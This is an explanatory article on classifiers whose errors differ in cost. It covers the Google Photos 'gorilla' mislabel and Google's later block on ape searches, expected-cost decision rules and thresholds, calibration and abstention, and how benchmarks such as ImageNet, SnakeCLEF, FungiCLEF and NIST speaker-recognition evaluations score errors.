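# Unequal and unknown error costs in classification, and when a classifier should abstain

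## Errors that differ in cost

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or an X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes. All classifiers make mistakes, and some mistakes do more harm than others. A spam filter that lets an advertisement through wastes a few seconds, while one that hides a job offer may make somebody miss out on the job. Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that takes such differences into account, either while training a classifier or when acting on its output. Researchers also study the related problem of when a classifier should give no answer. In practice, both areas require somebody to put a number on how bad each mistake is, which is often impossible.

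In the summer of 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google's new Photos app had labeled pictures of him and a friend, who is also Black, as "gorillas". The other albums in the screenshot he posted were labeled correctly. *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, from CBS News, listed them as airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes, cars and a graduation ceremony, so the app would have scored well on a simple count of right and wrong labels. The app had made other misclassifications too. The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported that it had tagged dogs as horses that May, and *Google racist blunder*, from International Business Times, reported that the Google executive Yonatan Zunger said it used to tag people of all races as dogs. An error count gives equal weight to labeling a dog as a horse and labeling a Black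 man as a gorilla, even though the second error is far more harmful.

Google removed the "gorilla" tag within days, according to The New Daily's *Google app tags black people as ‘gorillas’* (2015), and Zunger promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces. More than two years later the tag was still missing. For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), WIRED loaded 40,000 images into the app. Searches for pandas, poodles, baboons, gibbons and orangutans worked, but "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Google did have software that could recognise gorillas. When WIRED gave a photograph of a gorilla with baby twins to Google Lens, a feature inside the Photos app, it responded "Hmm… not seeing this clearly yet." Cloud Vision, the image-labelling service that Google sells to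 businesses, labelled the same photograph "western gorilla" with 94% confidence.

In May 2023 New York Times reporters tried again with 44 images. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reported that Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. The block looked wider than before, because searches for baboons and orangutans now failed too. Apple's app behaved in much the same way, although it found a roll of Gorilla Tape because the word was printed on it. Both apps could find lemurs. Amazon's app returned many kinds of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's OneDrive returned nothing for any animal. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the original error arose from training data with too few photographs of Black people, and that too few staff had tried the feature before its release.

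Nobody appears to have published a repeat of that test since, and the product has changed. Users can now switch between Ask Photos, a search feature built on Google's Gemini models, and the older search (Mangalam, 2026, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*). Google Photos still seems to block searches for certain words. *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (Android Authority, 2026) relayed a user's complaint that "weed" and "cannabis" returned nothing in either mode, while "hemp" found the pictures.

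Google's spokesman told the Times that apes were blocked because the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded the company's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, made a similar argument, weighing how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the damage done by getting it wrong. Such arguments about chances and costs have a standard mathematical form.

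### What a classifier outputs

Most image classifiers use a neural network to compute a score for each class, then convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The number for class y given input x is the class probability, written p(y|x), which is the model's estimate of how likely x is to belong to class y. The label is then picked by a rule that somebody has chosen, usually to show the class with the highest probability.

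Training adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce a penalty called the loss. The most common loss is cross-entropy, which for a training photograph x with true class y equals −ln p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, about 1.2 when it is 0.3, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Cross-entropy depends only on this probability, so if the network gives 0.3 to "person" for a photograph of a man, the loss is about 1.2 whether the remaining 0.7 goes to "dog" or to "gorilla".

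Class probabilities are only useful for weighing costs if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of all the mushrooms to which a calibrated classifier assigns a 2% chance of being poisonous, about 2% are poisonous. A classifier can be calibrated without being able to distinguish poisonous mushrooms from safe ones. In a wood where one mushroom in ten is poisonous, for example, a program that outputs "10%" for every photograph is perfectly calibrated.

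### The cost matrix and the expected-cost rule

A cost matrix lists the cost of each decision for each true class. The entry C(a,y) is the cost of decision a when the truth is y. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the starting point for much of the later work, allows costs to be measured in money, wasted time, or the severity of an illness. If every error costs 1 and every correct answer costs 0, the costs are uniform (also called 0-1 loss), and the average cost equals the error rate, as Turney points out in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*.

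An app that identifies mushrooms from photographs might label each one edible or poisonous. If it calls an edible mushroom poisonous, somebody loses a meal, at a cost of 1. If it calls a poisonous mushroom edible, somebody may end up in hospital or die, at a cost of 1,000. These figures are invented, but the large difference between them is realistic.

| Decision | Truly edible | Truly poisonous |
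|---|---|---|
| "Edible" | 0 | 1,000 |
| "Poisonous" | 1 | 0 |

For a given photograph nobody knows which column applies. The app has only its probabilities, so it has to average over them. The expected cost of a decision is its cost in each column, multiplied by the probability of that column and added up. The expected-cost rule is to choose the decision a that minimises

Σ_y p(y|x) C(a,y)

where the sum runs over all the classes y. Suppose the app gives a mushroom a 1% chance of being poisonous. The answer "edible" has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the answer "poisonous" has an expected cost of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The app should answer "poisonous", about a mushroom that is 99% likely to be edible.

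The best action can be to treat one class as true even when another is more probable, which Elkan calls the essence of cost-sensitive decision-making. If every error costs 1 and correct answers cost 0, the expected cost of answering a is the total probability of the other classes, 1 − p(a|x), which is smallest for the most probable class. An app that always shows its most probable label is therefore following the expected-cost rule, but its builder has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that all errors are equally bad.

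### The two-class threshold

With two classes the rule shrinks to a single number. Let q be the probability that the mushroom is poisonous, let M be the cost of missing a poisonous one, and let F be the cost of a false alarm. The answer "edible" has expected cost qM, and the answer "poisonous" has expected cost (1 − q)F. "Edible" is the better answer when

qM < (1 − q)F

Moving all the terms in q to the left gives q(M + F) < F, and so

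q < F / (F + M)

For the mushroom app, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + 1,000) = 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. Under uniform costs it is 1/2. The two thresholds give different answers for every mushroom whose chance of being poisonous lies between them, and that interval covers almost half of the range from 0 to 100%. At a 40% chance of poison, an app built on uniform costs answers "edible", at an expected cost of 400.

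Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. The app's makers therefore have to decide how many lost meals they would accept to prevent one poisoning, but they don't need to put a dollar value on a life. If correct answers also have costs, F and M each become the cost of the wrong answer minus the cost of the right answer for the same true class.

Those differences also explain an accounting error that Elkan found in the cost matrix for a well-known set of German loan data. The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing any applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so the two costs of refusing should be equal. The 1 is a forgone profit, measured from a different baseline than the 5. The error doesn't affect individual decisions, because the differences within each column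 are still correct, but it makes the totals wrong. Elkan compares four repaid loans with a group of four customers, one for each cell of the matrix. The bank's assets differ by 8 between the two groups, but the matrix gives a difference of 6.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, while refusing an honest one loses $20 in goodwill. Approving an honest purchase earns 2% of the price, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. By the same inequality, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase once it passes about 4%.

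### When the probabilities are wrong

A threshold as low as 1/1,001 requires very good calibration. Suppose the app gives each mushroom in a group a 0.05% chance of being poisonous, when 0.5% of the group are poisonous. Under uniform costs this error is harmless, because both figures are far below one half. With the mushroom costs, it leads the app to wrongly answer "edible", at a true expected cost of 5, when "poisonous" would have cost about 1. The error is also hard to detect, because a tester would need to check about 3,000 mushrooms from such a group and find none poisonous to be 95% confident that the poisonous rate is below 1/1,001.

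Some classifiers produce systematically wrong probabilities. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of an input as independent of each other within each class. They usually rank inputs in the right order, but their probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, so Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment. Lecture slides from LMU Munich include an example of this using the German loan data, with costs of 3 for a bad loan and 1 for refusing a good customer. In theory, the lender should require a 3/4 probability of repayment, but with XGBoost, a popular program for learning from tables of data, the threshold with the lowest cost in testing was far from 3/4.

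Distrust of the probabilities is also the best defence of Google's decision to remove the "gorilla" label. With another label, Google only raised the threshold. In 2020 the research group AlgorithmWatch showed that Google's image service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun", but labelled the same hand "tool" once a light overlay covered the skin. Google kept the "gun" label but now shows it only when the software's confidence is very high, according to Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. Removing "gorilla" altogether goes further, since no probability, however high, will bring the label back. For any finite error cost, the expected-cost rule would allow the label on a sufficiently clear photograph of a gorilla. But the rule assumes sound probabilities, and a network trained on too few photographs of Black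 people may assign high probabilities to wrong labels for those photographs.

The number of photographs has the same effect. If the app mislabels only one in ten million photographs of people, a billion such photographs still produce a hundred offensive labels. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, gave the Times a less flattering explanation, guessing that Google and Apple could probably tell apes from people by then but feared for their reputations. A cost matrix doesn't specify whose costs go into it, and a company's embarrassment differs from the injury to the person in the picture.

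### Unequal costs, unequal frequencies and unknown costs

People often confuse unequal costs with unequal class frequencies, but the two call for different remedies. Costs are unequal when one kind of error does more harm than another, as when calling a poisonous mushroom edible is worse than calling an edible one poisonous. Class frequencies are unequal when one class appears more often than another. A program that reads scanned English text meets far more O's than Q's, yet mistaking an O for a Q costs about as much as mistaking a Q for an O. Parra and colleagues, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, also name costs and class frequencies as separate sources of asymmetry.

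A change in how common each class is changes the probabilities but not the costs. Suppose the mushroom app learned from a collection in which half the photographs showed poisonous species, but only one mushroom in twenty is poisonous in the woods where people use it. The app assigns one photograph a 1% chance of showing a poisonous mushroom, which is odds of 1 to 99. The odds that a mushroom is poisonous were even in the collection but are 1 to 19 in the woods, so the corrected odds for the photograph are 1 to 99 × 19, or 1 to 1,881, a probability of about 0.05%. The app's answer should change from "poisonous" to "edible", although the costs are the same. Elkan proves the general formula, which here assumes that each class of mushroom looks the same in the woods as in the collection.

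One reason for the confusion is that engineers often treat both conditions the same way, by changing the mix of training examples. Another is that people mix up the questions in conversation. When someone asked in the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets how to deal with a rare class, Elkan (2001) replied in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* that his new paper with B. Zadrozny "answers precisely this question", but the paper was about decisions in which both the costs and the probabilities are unknown.

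Only some unknown costs can be estimated from data. In the cases Zadrozny and Elkan studied, the cost differs from example to example and a program can learn to estimate it, much as a bank can learn from its records what fraud tends to cost. No such records exist for the harm of calling a man a gorilla. Turney suggests describing uncertainty about costs with a probability distribution over possible values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made uncertainty about objectives central to a wider argument about AI.

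Uncertainty about costs does not affect every decision. If the mushroom app's makers know only that a poisoning is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as a lost meal, the threshold lies between 1/101 and 1/10,001. A mushroom with a 5% chance of being poisonous should be classified as poisonous at any ratio in that range. If the chance is 1 in 500, the right answer depends on the exact ratio, which the makers do not know.

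The app could also abstain on such a mushroom. Abstention means declining to label an input and passing it to a fallback, such as a person. In the cost matrix, it is an extra row, which Turney labels "unknown". How much doubt justifies abstaining depends on the cost of the fallback. Google's block on apes is a blunt form of abstention because it covers every photograph of a gorilla, however clear. The fallback is the user, who has to scroll through the library to find the photographs.

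## Why benchmarks count every error alike

Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test inputs with known labels and a rule for scoring the answers. Most of these rules give every error the same cost, but the best-known image benchmark, ImageNet, at first also used a rule with unequal costs. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. In 2010 its makers began a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), in which programs had to recognise 1,000 of those categories. The first rules (ImageNet, 2010) contained two criteria, one "treating all categories equally" and one that penalised some errors more than others. The organisers dropped the second criterion in 2012.

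### Three ways to score an answer

Each photograph in the contest has one official label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A program can't know which of the two the label names, so the organisers let it submit up to five guesses per image and counted only the best one. If image i has true class C_i, the guesses are c_i1 to c_i5, and d(c, C) is the cost of guessing c when the truth is C, the error over N images is

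(1/N) Σ_i min_j d(c_ij, C_i)

For top-5 error, d is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, so the formula gives the share of images for which all five guesses are wrong. Top-1 error uses only the program's most confident guess and is the ordinary error rate.

Hierarchical error changes d, the cost of a guess, to the height of the lowest common ancestor of the guessed and true classes, which is the lowest point in the hierarchy above both. The height of a point is the number of steps on the longest path from it down to a class at the bottom, so a right guess costs 0. Two breeds of dog meet at a low point, while a dog and a container ship meet near the top, so mistaking a dog for a ship has a higher cost than mistaking one breed for the other.

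Top-5 error can hide a dangerous answer. If a program's first guess for an image of a deadly mushroom is an edible species and its fifth guess is correct, the image counts as a success.

### What the matching rankings show

Russakovsky and colleagues write that all three measures "produced the same ordering of results" in practice, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error, as the simplest and most suitable. The results in ImageNet (2012) therefore have a single error column. Berg, Li and Deng (2010) were slightly more cautious in their slides from the first contest, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, calling the order "almost the same".

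The full 2010 results, which ImageNet also published, are consistent with the slides. If the eleven teams are ranked by their best entries, top-5 error and hierarchical error give the same order except that the University of Tokyo and UC Irvine, third and fourth on top-5 error, swap places on hierarchical error.

The same results show why the rankings agree so well. A correct guess adds nothing to hierarchical error, so hierarchical error equals the share of images missed multiplied by the average height of a miss. The last column below is one published score divided by the other.

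| Team | Top-5 error | Hierarchical error | Average height of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC (winner) | 28.2% | 2.11 | 7.5 |
| XRCE | 33.6% | 2.56 | 7.6 |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6% | 3.65 | 8.2 |
| UC Irvine | 46.6% | 3.63 | 7.8 |
| IBM | 70.1% | 6.07 | 8.7 |
| SRI International | 75.1% | 6.67 | 8.9 |

SRI, in tenth place, had 2.7 times as many misses as the winner, but their average height was only 1.2 times as great. The number of misses therefore accounts for most of the difference in hierarchical error between the two. The winning team also submitted an entry tuned for hierarchical error, which lowered that error by less than 0.2%.

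This was a reasonable argument for dropping a redundant column, but it has little bearing on rare, harmful confusions, because both scores are averages over a very large number of images. In 2011 the organisers divided the heights by the maximum possible height, so no error could count for more than 1 (ImageNet, 2011). With 100,000 test images, one wrong answer adds at most 0.00001 to the score. An error like the one in Google Photos could happen ten times without visibly changing an entry's rank.

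Rankings by error count and by cost can also disagree sharply. Suppose two versions of the mushroom app each classify 10,000 mushrooms. Version A makes 400 errors, and in 10 of them it calls a poisonous mushroom edible. Version B makes 600 errors, but only one of that kind. A leaderboard would put A first, with an error rate of 4% against 6%. The app's costs are 1,000 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible and 1 for any other error, so A's errors cost 390 + 10,000 = 10,390 and B's cost 599 + 1,000 = 1,599. ILSVRC's two rankings agreed because the entries made similar mixes of mild and severe errors, as the hierarchy measures severity. Nobody had checked whether the mixes were similar by any other measure.

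### More confusions than test images

A classifier with K classes can mistake each class for K − 1 others, so a full cost matrix has K(K − 1) entries for errors. A thousand classes give 999,000 entries, and 20,000 classes, slightly fewer than the 21,841 categories in all of ImageNet, give about 400 million. Someone who took ten seconds to set each cost would need about 2,800 hours for the smaller matrix and 1.1 million hours for the larger one.

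Tests have too few images to show which of these entries matter. Since 2011 the ILSVRC test set has contained 100,000 images, 100 for each class. If only the first guess counts, each image can reveal at most one of the 999,000 possible confusions. A classifier that got every image wrong, each time in a different way, would reveal a tenth of them. A classifier that is right 90% of the time makes 10,000 errors, which cover at most 1%. Much larger tests have the same problem. *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2010) used 4.5 million test images and 10,184 categories. That many categories allow about 104 million confusions, and the images could reveal little more than 4% of them.

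An error that never appears in a test may still be common enough to matter. If a classifier labels 100 photographs of a poisonous species and calls none of them edible, the true rate of that error could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. With the mushroom app's costs, a 3% rate means an expected cost of 30 for every mushroom of that species.

The matrix is easier to fill in if most of its entries are irrelevant. Deng and colleagues found some evidence that they are, since their classifiers mostly confused related classes. For a German shepherd, "husky" was harder to rule out than "dishrag". Someone writing down costs could begin with the likely confusions and leave the rest at a default value. That would save a lot of work, but it would also leave the default on unlikely errors with very high costs, which are the main reason for having a cost matrix.

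### How many errors are really errors

Scores also depend on the labels, and many ImageNet labels are open to dispute. The organisers checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled the 50,000 validation images, a separate set with public labels that most researchers use to report their scores. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

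Much of the gap probably comes from how ImageNet's makers collected the labels, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) describe in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. A search for, say, "whippet" supplied both the picture and its proposed label. Paid workers then judged whether the picture contained a whippet, without knowing what the other classes were. They therefore didn't know that they had to tell apart, for example, the 24 breeds of terrier on the list, which few people can do. Volkov and colleagues found a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" that was really a sidewinder, a near-identical American species. They confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

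As classifiers improve, wrong labels may account for a growing share of their remaining errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the validation images and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Among those for which the new annotations were clear, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a strong classifier, ViT-3B, made on 20,000 validation images. Earlier researchers had already listed several acceptable labels for these images. A panel of five reviewers discussed the disputed cases and used image searches to settle some of them. For example, they accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car after recognising a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis. They judged 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) to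 be correct, unclear or the result of a faulty label.

Of the other 378 errors, about 41% were major, meaning that anyone who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong, as when the model called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The rest were minor, such as mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, both large white dog breeds. So only about 23% of the 676 errors that a benchmark would have counted were major. Most confused pairs of classes appeared only once or twice, so a short list of serious confusions would have missed most of the errors.

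The panel graded mistakes by how obvious they were, which doesn't always match how harmful they are. Calling dough a jigsaw puzzle is an obvious mistake that hurts nobody, while mistaking a deadly mushroom for an edible lookalike would probably count as minor because many people would make the same mistake. The reviewers also warned that their grades reflected the worldview of five people who were not experts on animal species.

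### The case for uniform costs

Besides the size of the matrix, one good reason for benchmark designers to count errors equally is that users disagree about which errors are worse. A forager using the mushroom app cares mostly about poisonous species that it calls edible. A hospital trying to find out what a patient has eaten may care more about confusions between two poisonous species, because the two can require different treatments. For a biologist counting species in a wood, every wrong name spoils one record. No single matrix suits all three, and ILSVRC was not built for any particular user. Berg and colleagues wrote in their slides that categorisation was "not the end goal" but should provide information for other tasks.

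One argument for counting every error alike is that a benchmark should measure how well a program recognises things, and each user can apply the expected-cost rule afterwards. But users need good class probabilities to apply that rule, and top-1 and top-5 error don't measure how good the probabilities are. A classifier that gives the right class a probability of 51% gets full marks, the same as one that gives it 99.9%.

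A single number also makes results comparable across papers and years, and uniform costs stop a laboratory from choosing a cost matrix that favours its own model. Even correcting the labels disrupts comparisons. Volkov and colleagues warn that scores on their new labels, which accept any valid answer, are not directly comparable with a decade of older scores. These are reasons to share a scoring rule, but that rule could be a published matrix with unequal costs. A benchmark can also report two scores, as ILSVRC did for two years.

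Wrong labels are a more technical reason to count every error alike. Suppose a test set contains an edible mushroom wrongly labelled "poisonous". An app that correctly answers "edible" gets a penalty of 1 under uniform costs and 1,000 under the app's cost matrix, so a handful of bad labels could outweigh every real error in the test. People can reduce this problem by checking the errors with large penalties by hand, much as the five reviewers did with their 676. They would still miss any poisonous mushroom mislabelled "edible" that the app also classified as edible, because the test would not count it as an error.

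Finally, the error rate may be a fair guide to costs even though it ignores them. Suppose classifier A makes only mistakes that classifier B also makes, with the same wrong labels. Then A costs no more than B under any cost matrix in which the correct answer has the lowest cost, so every user should prefer A. Vasudevan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mistakes of more accurate ImageNet models were typically subsets of those of less accurate ones. But in their own comparison, the more accurate model, Greedy Soups, corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes and made 170 apparent mistakes on images that ViT-3B had got right. Some, but not all, of these 170 turned out to be acceptable answers.

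Greedy Soups made fewer major errors than the other model, about 89 against 155, but it also made fewer errors overall, and the proportion of major ones did not differ significantly between the two. Counting all errors alike therefore ranked these two models correctly by the panel's standard too. The reviewers still saw how such a count could mislead. They collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made major errors, and imagined one model that gets 40 right and makes only minor mistakes on the rest, and another that gets 55 right but makes only major mistakes on the rest. The first model might be better for some uses despite its lower score.

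### Scoring in 2025 and 2026

Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts every error alike, remains the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues, and researchers still mostly use the original 2012 labels. The team's corrected labels make the scoring fairer. GPT-5.4 rises from 72.5% to 77.6% because more of its answers now count as right, but its remaining errors still count equally, regardless of the harm they could cause. Guo likewise ranks models by plain accuracy on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model failed to classify. Correcting its labels changed the accuracy figures more than the rankings.

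The evidence is less complete for multimodal benchmarks, which test models on images and text together. VQA v2, a widely used set of questions about pictures, has ten human answers for each question. As Guo describes its scoring rule, a model fails a question if fewer than three of the ten people gave its answer. The rule allows for the fact that people often disagree about what a picture shows, but it ignores what a wrong answer might cost. Some newer benchmarks do assign explicit costs to errors.

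## Scores that take costs into account

SnakeCLEF, a yearly contest in identifying snakes from photographs, covered 1,784 species in its 2023 and 2024 editions. A full cost matrix for that many species has almost 3.2 million entries for errors. The organisers needed only four costs, because they sorted the species into venomous and harmless groups and set one error cost for each combination of true and predicted group.

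| True species | Wrong answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Another harmless species | 1 |
| Harmless | A venomous species | 2 |
| Venomous | Another venomous species | 2 |
| Venomous | A harmless species | 5 |

Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues chose these numbers themselves in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023* and don't claim that the numbers reflect real risks. They assumed that one antivenom works against every bite and does no serious harm to people who don't need it. In reality there are hundreds of antivenoms, and an unnecessary dose can cause a severe allergic reaction or death.

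Even these rough costs changed the winner in 2023. The team word2vector came first with a total cost of 908, against 1,409 for the runner-up, BBracke, but BBracke led on macro F1, which ignores venom, by 61.4% to 53.6%. (F1 combines the share of a species' snakes that a program identifies correctly with the share of its labels for that species that are correct, and macro F1 is the average over all species.) In uncertain cases, word2vector's program chose a venomous species if one was among its five best guesses, and the organisers suspect that this explains the reversal. Word2vector's cost advantage came entirely from the Indian snakes, as BBracke had the lower cost on those from Central America.

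The 2024 edition kept the same costs. In *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024*, Picek, Hrúz and Durso ranked the teams by total cost and by a second score that combines F1 with the rates of the four confusions, and the two rankings were identical. *Transfer Learning with Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Snake Identification* (2024) reports accuracy for a few entries. The winner identified 72% of the snakes correctly and the organisers' sample program 40%, so at least those two rank in the same order by accuracy as by cost.

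### The mushroom contest

A sister contest, FungiCLEF, set almost the same task as the mushroom app. In *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, Picek, Šulc and Matas gave a cost of 100 to calling a poisonous species edible and 1 to calling an edible species poisonous, without deriving the ratio from medical data. The contest had three scores: the share of wrong species names, the average cost of edibility mistakes, and a combination of the two, which decided the official ranking. The table shows the top five of the seven teams, and lower is better in every column.

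| Team | Wrong species | Edibility cost | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| IES | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.362 |
| jack-etheredge | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.407 |
| upupup | 0.377 | 0.072 | 0.513 |
| chirmy | 0.269 | 0.396 | 0.667 |
| TingTing1999 | 0.275 | 0.438 | 0.693 |

Each column has a different winner. The team upupup came fifth on species names but first on edibility, while chirmy came second on names but had about five times the edibility cost of the three leaders. Teams could enter a different program for each score, so the columns don't add up, and the table is better for comparing teams than programs.

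The order of the top three teams on edibility means little, however. About 4,500 of the 22,412 test observations, a fifth, counted towards the final ranking. Calling one poisonous mushroom edible therefore adds about 0.022 to a team's average cost, more than twice the gap between first and third place. None of the three teams can have made more than three such mistakes.

In the previous year's contest, one team won on every score, but second and third place swapped when the score took edibility into account. Picek, Šulc and colleagues, in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, also tried a score for biologists looking for new species. Missing a species absent from the training data cost 10, and wrongly answering "unknown" cost only 0.1, since a person can quickly check such a case.

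FungiCLEF dropped its error costs in 2025. That year's contest was about rare species with at most four training examples each, and it ranked entries by top-5 accuracy (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025*). The related benchmark described in *FungiTastic* (Picek, 2025) still offers the 100-to-1 costs as an optional score. The 2026 programme in *LifeCLEF 2026 Teaser* seems to include neither mushrooms nor snakes.

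### Heart diagnoses and voices

Physicians set the values in the scoring matrix for the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenges of 2020 and 2021, in which programs diagnosed heart conditions from electrocardiograms. The values were rewards instead of costs. A correct diagnosis earned full credit, and a wrong one earned partial credit if cardiologists judged that it would lead to treatment or outcomes similar to those of the correct one. Some pairs of labels, such as "right bundle branch block" and "complete right bundle branch block", counted as the same diagnosis. The organisers scaled the total so that a perfect program scored 1 and a program that always reported a normal rhythm scored 0.

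The longest-running example comes from speaker recognition, in which a program decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested such programs since 1996. A miss is a failure to recognise the target speaker, and a false alarm is a match with somebody else. In its plan for the 2024 evaluation, NIST (2024) defines the detection cost as

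C_miss × P_target × (miss rate) + C_fa × (1 − P_target) × (false-alarm rate)

where C_miss and C_fa are the costs of the two errors and P_target is the assumed share of recordings that contain the target. NIST sets both costs to 1 but assumes that targets are rare, with a P_target of 0.01 in one version and 0.005 in another. It then divides by the cost of a program that rejects every recording, which leaves

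(miss rate) + β × (false-alarm rate)

with β equal to 99 or 199, and averages the two results. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore adds about as much to the first version as missing every target. A cost ratio of 99 with equally common classes would have given the same β, so in this score unequal costs and unequal frequencies are interchangeable.

NIST fixes the threshold in advance from β, and the programs have to use it, so the ranking depends on calibration as well as on how well a program tells voices apart. *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition* (Doddington, 2012) examines this in detail. On NIST's leaderboard for a challenge that began in 2020, an entry from a team called LEAP apparently had an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent) of 4.9%, far better than the 9.2% and 15.6% of two teams ranked above it. Its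 cost would have been about 0.21 with the best threshold, but at the fixed threshold it was 0.93, barely better than rejecting everybody, and LEAP came 27th.

Changing the costs also seems to change what people build. In 2010 NIST introduced new cost values that put more weight on false alarms, and Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*, found lower false-alarm rates in many of the systems. Such low rates are hard to measure because, by a rule of thumb that NIST used, a dependable estimate requires about 30 observed errors. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires 30,000 recordings of people other than the target speaker. NIST supplied about 300,000 per test condition where it could. FungiCLEF's leaders made at most three dangerous mistakes each, far too few for a dependable estimate by the same rule.

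NIST updated its costs again for the 2024 evaluation, which is still the latest in the series according to *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026). Others have adopted the formula. For example, TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan* for a 2026 contest uses it as a secondary score, with a P_target of 0.01.

### Where two classifiers swap places

All these contests fix their costs before anyone submits an entry. If the costs are uncertain, it helps to know the cost ratio at which the ranking changes. In the earlier comparison of two versions of the mushroom app, A made 390 false alarms and 10 dangerous mistakes, while B made 599 false alarms and one dangerous mistake. If a poisoning is r times as bad as a lost meal, A's errors cost 390 + 10r and B's cost 599 + r. These are equal when 9r = 209, or r ≈ 23, so B is better only if a poisoning is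 more than about 23 times as bad as a lost meal.

| Cost ratio r | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 |
| 10 | 490 | 609 |
| 100 | 1,390 | 699 |
| 1,000 | 10,390 | 1,599 |

The app's makers therefore don't need to know r exactly. Anyone who thinks a poisoning is at least 24 times as bad as a lost meal should choose B.

Ho and Wookey (2020) found a similar reversal in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*. They trained networks to pick out a rare handwritten digit, with an invented cost of $2,000 for a miss and $100 for a false alarm. Networks trained with those costs made more errors than ordinary networks (0.91% against 0.37%), but their errors cost less ($2.81 per image against $5.78). Given the average error counts, the ordinary networks would be cheaper if a miss cost less than about 3.9 times as much as a false alarm.

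Cost curves, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte introduced in 2000, show such comparisons for every ratio at once. Let p be the share of mushrooms that are poisonous, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. The horizontal axis of the graph combines the three numbers into one:

x = pM / (pM + (1 − p)F)

This is the share of the worst possible total cost that would come from poisonous mushrooms. It runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses matter. The vertical axis shows the classifier's cost as a fraction of that worst possible total:

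y = x × (miss rate) + (1 − x) × (false-alarm rate)

Each classifier with a fixed threshold appears as a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. If 500 of the 10,000 mushrooms are poisonous, A's line falls from 4.1% to 2% and B's from 6.3% to 0.2%. The lines cross at x = 0.55, which again corresponds to a cost ratio of 23. A classifier that outputs probabilities has one line for each possible threshold, and its cost curve follows the lowest line at each x.

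The graph can also include two programs whose answers don't depend on the photograph. One always answers "edible" and the other always answers "poisonous". At a ratio of 1,000, the second program would ruin 9,500 meals and poison nobody, for a total cost of 9,500. Version A has a total cost of 10,390, so its users would be better off with the program that always answers "poisonous", even though Version A is 96% accurate.

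### Averaging over unknown costs

People who compare many classifiers usually want a single number rather than a cost curve. One obvious choice is the curve's average height. This is almost the same as the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome. If the app gives a mushroom a probability q of being poisonous, it scores (1 − q)² when the mushroom is poisonous and q² when it is edible.

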